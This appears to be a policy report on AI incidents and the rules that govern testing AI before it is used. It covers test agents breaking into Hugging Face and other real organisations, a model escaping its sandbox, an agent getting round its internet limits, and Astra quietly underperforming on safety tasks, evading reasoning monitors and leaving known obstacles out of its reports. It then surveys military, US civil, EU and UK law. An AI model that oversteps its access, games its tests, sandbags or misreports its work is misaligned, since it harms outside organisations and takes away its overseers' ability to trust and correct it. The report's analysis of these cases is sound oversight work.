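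Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, thought the agents attacked more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. On either account, an ordinary incentive to score well was enough to lead them to break into a real system. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack.

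METR did this work with another research group, Redwood Research. Their 91-page analysis is the closest thing to an independent inquiry, but Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account of the period in May and June when the company could most easily have prevented the breach.

### Incidents at Anthropic

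Anthropic's first known case was milder. During a test, a researcher's simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic described this in April and wrote that the model had not reached its own weights or the company's internal systems. The final version had further training against such behaviour.

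On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed more serious cases, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April, so up to about three months passed before disclosure, compared with days in the Hugging Face case. Harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

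The organisations whose systems Anthropic's and OpenAI's test agents entered had not agreed to take part in the tests, and could not have read a warning or restricted the agents' permissions beforehand. In the coding-agent failures at Replit and Amazon, by contrast, a customer or an employee had given the agent access to the system it damaged.

### Why a limit at release comes too late

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model rated "High" is deployed. Only a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, and it took no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the development rule had not yet applied to any model when the agents broke in.

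This is hard to avoid because a developer learns how dangerous a model is by testing it, and testing its full ability requires switching off some of the safeguards. The most dangerous configuration of a model may therefore be running before anyone knows its risk rating. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, its customers were using a safer system than its researchers were running with a path to the internet.

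A model can also be in use for weeks before its release is announced. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. That review, the company's first of its kind, shows that Anthropic had recognised the risk. By 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company's own policy required it to publish its assessment when these partners received access, rather than at the public announcement. Whichever reading is correct, the model was working on real software for weeks while outsiders had no assessment to read.

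A later boundary makes sense for misuse by customers, who have no access before release, but it does not address harm that a model causes while carrying out a task for its own developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

### Does Astra stay within its task?

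OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

AISI obtained a very different result. In its simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September. OpenAI counted attempts, whereas AISI's figure is for completed attacks, and a more capable model may finish more of the attacks it begins. OpenAI had also modelled its test on a known failure, and a model can improve greatly on a familiar problem while still behaving badly in a new one.

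OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release, and the change log states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, OpenAI found in November that Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, including attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this. Developers increasingly use models to help test other models, so such underperformance could make a new model look safer than it is.

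GPT-6 Cyber attacked decoy targets outside its assignment in 0.07% of tests without explicit safety instructions and in none with them, according to Atom Heart Magazine. That is far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 49.5% in the same test. But GPT-6 Cyber's training included an imitation of the Hugging Face incident, so a test in an unfamiliar setting, like AISI's, would be a better check.

### Pauses, a shelved model and safety cases

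After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It isolated its test systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring, and delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Despite OpenAI's new measures, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

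OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished model from customers because of how it behaved. The decision hurt OpenAI commercially, since it was competing closely with Anthropic.

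The company resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. Removing access is more reliable than training an agent to respect a limit, just as Replit's customers are safer when the agent has no permission to change live data. But it also makes tests less realistic, because customers will often give the released model internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that the new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The new model also shows more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it is better at evading the software that monitors its reasoning. Without a published standard for either problem, outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI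 considered GPT-6.2 acceptable but not GPT-6.1.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants and railways. An AI developer would have to explain what the model might do during training, what would contain it, and who would notice if containment failed.

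This would move the decision to a better point, but the developer could not yet test the model itself, so its argument would have to rest on earlier models and on the strength of the containment, which engineers can test beforehand. A safety case for the July evaluation would have had to address the unauthorised messages from May. It would have helped only if its reader had known about them and had the power to stop the test.

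## What the law requires before live use, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's proposed safety cases would be voluntary. When governments require evidence before an AI system goes live, they usually tie the requirement to an event, such as fielding a weapon, selling a medical device or putting a product on the European market. A system that goes live without such an event may avoid the requirement. Many of the rules are also internal orders, which the organisation they bind can change or waive.

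### How Directive 3000.09 treats targeting software

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, point them out, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

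The operator's selection has to be specific. An operator can choose a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general order to attack any tank of a certain model does not count. A weapon that found and attacked tanks by itself under such an order would be autonomous.

Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic operational tests and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but that clause does not cover the tests.

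Calling a project a prototype does not exempt it from these rules, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the purchasing method.

The Maven Smart System is harder to classify. The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven recommends targets and weapons but carries no weapon. Pentagon lawyers could therefore place it outside the directive. They could also treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts the equipment a weapon needs as part of the weapon system. The directive would then require the tests but not the senior review, because a person approves each target.

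Outsiders cannot tell which reading the Pentagon uses. In 2023, a spokesperson said it could not comment on any particular weapon's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

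CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply the definition too narrowly, considering individual drones or missiles but not the software that commands many of them. That software may soon choose targets and order strikes without a person, and CSIS wants the directive to cover any software agent that can do this. The change would be useful for future systems, but it would not cover Maven as officials describe it today. People approved the target at Minab, so a definition that applies only when there is no human operator would not have required any further testing.

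### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised version appears to be public, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the latest update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it.

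Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from targeting recommendations. He assumes that the update should cover decision support, which the 2023 text barely covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest revision with tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

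Those terms may soon matter more, because in April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg saw the unpublished document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If such a system could select and attack targets, the 2023 directive would class it as autonomous even if a person was watching and could stop it, and it would normally need the senior review. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the reply may both be accurate, since the doctrine is about possible future systems and the reply is about present ones.

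### The independent test office

Directive 3000.09 makes the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for much of the supervision of testing. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyer would judge whether weapons work. Under federal law, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed an operational test. The office approves the test plan and reports the results to Congress. The contractor's staff may take part only as much as they would in combat. Suppliers' engineers worked beside soldiers in Maven's exercises with the 18th Airborne Corps, so those exercises probably would not have qualified as operational tests.

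That trigger suits aircraft better than software, because the Pentagon can give software to every user on the first day. Programmes on its separate software pathway do not count as major programmes, whatever they cost. The office can add other programmes to its oversight list, but making Maven a programme of record would not by itself guarantee an independent test.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office does duplicate some work, since each military service has its own operational test agency, and a second layer of review takes time.

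The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. According to its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some processes but left the office with less capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. For about two months, they also had trouble getting test data because work on a support contract had stopped.

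Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented shortcomings. These staff had lost colleagues to the cuts and were not neutral. GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed because of an undocumented shortcoming, but a shortage of testers makes such failures harder to find, so the lack of a known case is not very reassuring.

GAO paid particular attention to the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track pathway for prototypes and equipment that the services want within about five years. The office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this pathway. Staff feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational tests. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes.

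### What Congress has added

Because Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy and not a statute, a defense secretary can rewrite it, and the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January may be able to waive parts of it. Congress has so far mainly asked for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 deals with notification of waivers under the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Legislators can learn from a notification that officials skipped a review, but notification does not prevent officials from skipping it.

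The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft act for fiscal 2027 goes much further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators find out how a site like the Minab school ended up on a target list, if the final definitions cover the software that recommends targets.

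The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The Senate draft would give the test office more work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A legal duty to test would have little effect if the office could not supervise the tests.

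### Civil agencies, clinics and power plants

US civil agencies work under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it against the results expected in real use and write an impact assessment. If the supplier will not show how the model works, the agency can test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and some limited pilots are exempt.

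The duty falls on the organisation that will rely on the system, which is best placed to know its own data and staff. But M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. Under President Biden, separate rules for those systems required realistic tests of high-impact AI. President Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and its guidance. The White House gave officials 90 days to write a new policy, which should resemble the civil rules "to the extent appropriate", and 120 days to submit standard test methods.

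Some of GenAI.mil may fall under the civilian rules, because the legal definition of a national security system excludes routine administration such as payroll. That would make little difference to someone drafting a memo, because drafting a memo is unlikely to count as high-impact use.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence from the manufacturer before it allows most higher-risk devices onto the market. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions:

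- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional and not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, saying it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, such software had to offer several options to be sure of staying outside the rules.

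A tool like Penda's AI Consult might fall outside device regulation in the United States because it reads typed notes and gives a reason for each warning. But a language model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The clinician can still compare the advice with the guidelines, so requiring a reason is useful, though it protects patients less than it would with software that follows fixed rules. An AI scribe that only writes up a visit also generally falls outside device regulation.

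The FDA's last condition for exempting software from device regulation is that a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations. Directive 3000.09 has no close equivalent. It requires understandable controls and data sources that staff can audit, but only in weapon systems. If the Pentagon does not consider a targeting tool a weapon system, the directive does not require the tool to show the basis for its recommendations.

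The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems in December 2025. They advise operators of plants such as power stations and waterworks to test AI before live use, keep people responsible for decisions and be able to return to conventional controls. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is sensible but voluntary. An industry's existing safety rules may apply whether or not the operator uses AI.

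State laws on the most powerful models mostly address developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, another of these laws, takes effect in January 2027. A hospital that buys a product built on one of these models may learn something about the danger of a cyberattack from these disclosures, but not how often the product leaves a drug out of a patient's notes.

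### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Before selling a "high-risk" system or putting it into service, the provider must test it against metrics defined in advance and complete a conformity assessment. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. In many cases the provider may do the assessment itself, but an outside body must usually assess AI that forms part of a medical device.

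Under the act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider. For example, a company that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants would become responsible for testing it. The original provider normally has to supply the technical information that the new provider needs.

An exception applies if the original provider clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A warning like the one OpenAI attached to Whisper might qualify, depending on its wording. The deployer would then have all of a provider's duties but much less information for carrying them out. That may be fair to a developer that advised against the use, but it makes the required tests harder to do well.

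None of this applies to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because European governments wanted to keep defence under national control. The exemption depends on use, so the act does not cover an army's purely military use of a civil model, but it does cover a military system that a police force later adopts. The change-of-purpose rule therefore does not apply when a consumer product moves into a targeting centre.

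The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, deployers in Europe have to rely on older laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection.

The UK defence ministry's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09, because it covers AI across the ministry's work, including decision support, and not just in weapons. Teams must assess safety, legal and ethical risks and plan tests for the whole life of a system. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. But JSP 936 is an internal directive, so the ministry supervises itself, and a person harmed by a poorly tested system could not simply sue under it.

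### Who must do what, and before which event

| Rules | Who must act | What they must do, and when | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, tests | The US military organisation responsible for the weapon | Realistic tests and legal review before fielding; more tests after changes | Cyber tools, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Three senior Pentagon officials | Approve before formal development and again before fielding | Semi-autonomous weapons, some defensive systems, urgent waivers |
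| US law on operational testing | The military, under the independent test office | Operational test before production passes the low-rate stage | Programmes that do not count as major, unless the office adds them |
| M-25-21 | The US agency using the AI | Tests and impact assessment before high-impact use | National security systems, some pilots, waivers |
| FDA device rules | The manufacturer | Evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, for most higher-risk devices | Decision support that meets the four conditions |
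| CISA's joint guidance | Operators of industrial systems | Recommended tests before live use | Voluntary for everyone |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | Publish risk assessments by the time of release | Smaller developers, and deployers that do not develop such models |
| EU AI Act | The provider, or a deployer that changes the purpose | Tests and conformity assessment before sale or use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Exclusively military, defence or national security use |
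| JSP 936 | UK defence teams | Risk assessments and test plans before use and throughout a system's life | Internal policy, with no outside enforcement |

### Where the duties stop

The clearest gap in the rules appears when a system's purpose changes. If US officers start using a chatbot approved for office work to summarise intelligence about possible targets, they may need a new security approval, but no public rule clearly requires a new operational test of the summaries. Directive 3000.09 shows that such a rule is workable. It requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon gets substantially different missions, surroundings or targets, but the Pentagon does not apply this requirement to software that only advises.

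Rules on updates usually depend on someone deciding whether a change is important. For autonomous weapons, the directive requires a new review when the algorithms "substantially differ". The EU will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth ordered the services in September 2026 not to repeat a counter-drone system's safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. He also told approvers to reuse test results from other parts of government.

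Requiring a new test only when a change is large enough avoids pointless repetition when a radar gets a new cable. With a language model, it is much harder to judge beforehand which changes matter, as xAI found when a few lines of instructions altered Grok's behaviour. A deployer may need to test the new version to learn whether the change was large enough to require a test. Running a short, fixed set of questions after every update would partly solve this problem with little effort.

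Trump's June memorandum tells agencies, including the Pentagon, to ensure through contracts or other means that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should prevent unexpected changes during a mission, but an official approving an update still needs test results to know what it will do.

Decision support is the gap that affects the most people in live operations, because US and European rules place their strictest duties on other uses of AI. The Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets from 2021 apply to advisory software as well as weapons, and they call for verification and real-time monitoring. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the tenets, pointed out that they are in a memo and not a department instruction.

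GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign because it means they looked for them. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. But a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system has probably not planned for the distribution shifts the system will face.

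Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot measure the other gaps. They cannot tell, for example, whether the Pentagon tests Maven more strictly than any public rule requires. Under the June memorandum, part of the new policy will be in a classified annex, and agencies will publish test methods only "where appropriate". Armies have good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but it is harder to see why the public cannot know whether an independent test took place or which version of the software was tested.

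Finally, the law divides duties among organisations that each see only part of the system. California's rules apply to the developer, the FDA's usually apply to the company that sells the finished device, and M-25-21 applies to the agency that uses the system. Each can meet its duties while nobody tests the whole system with real users. At Minab, Palantir and some CENTCOM staff had different ideas about who was supposed to notice outdated intelligence, and none of the public rules would have settled the question before the strike.

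The Pentagon's rules for code are clearer. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, development teams remain fully accountable for code that AI writes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must review this code before integration, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. None of these rules would be hard to adapt to intelligence summaries, although checking a summary against its sources takes longer than running an automated test.

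### Does existing law already reach the deployer?

Some officials see no need for separate duties for AI. A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). On this view, a commander who attacks a school because of bad information has the same legal duties whether the information came from a model, a map or an analyst.

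There is a strong case for relying on general laws rather than detailed test rules for AI. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and UN investigators applied that standard to Minab without needing a law on AI. Doctors remain responsible for the notes they sign. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker. These laws apply whether or not a tool is called decision support, and they still apply after it is updated or put to a new purpose. A detailed test rule could also be out of date by the time it takes effect.

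Liability rules mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and the injured person has to discover what went wrong. A patient harmed because an AI system added an invented allergy to their medical record would have trouble proving the error if the supplier had erased the recording of the appointment. Conscientious deployers also have difficulty taking proper care without test results. For example, an officer who does not know how often a targeting tool relies on old data cannot judge how much time to spend checking its output.

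Liability can still encourage testing before use when the deployer expects to pay for its mistakes. A hospital has that incentive because patients can sue it and its insurer may ask about its precautions. The US military has much less incentive because federal law bars compensation claims arising from its combat activities in wartime. The families in Minab cannot use an American negligence suit to obtain the target file or find out what the software recommended. Existing law holds the commander responsible when the military uses decision-support tools, but it gives outsiders few ways to find out whether anyone tested the tool the commander relied on.
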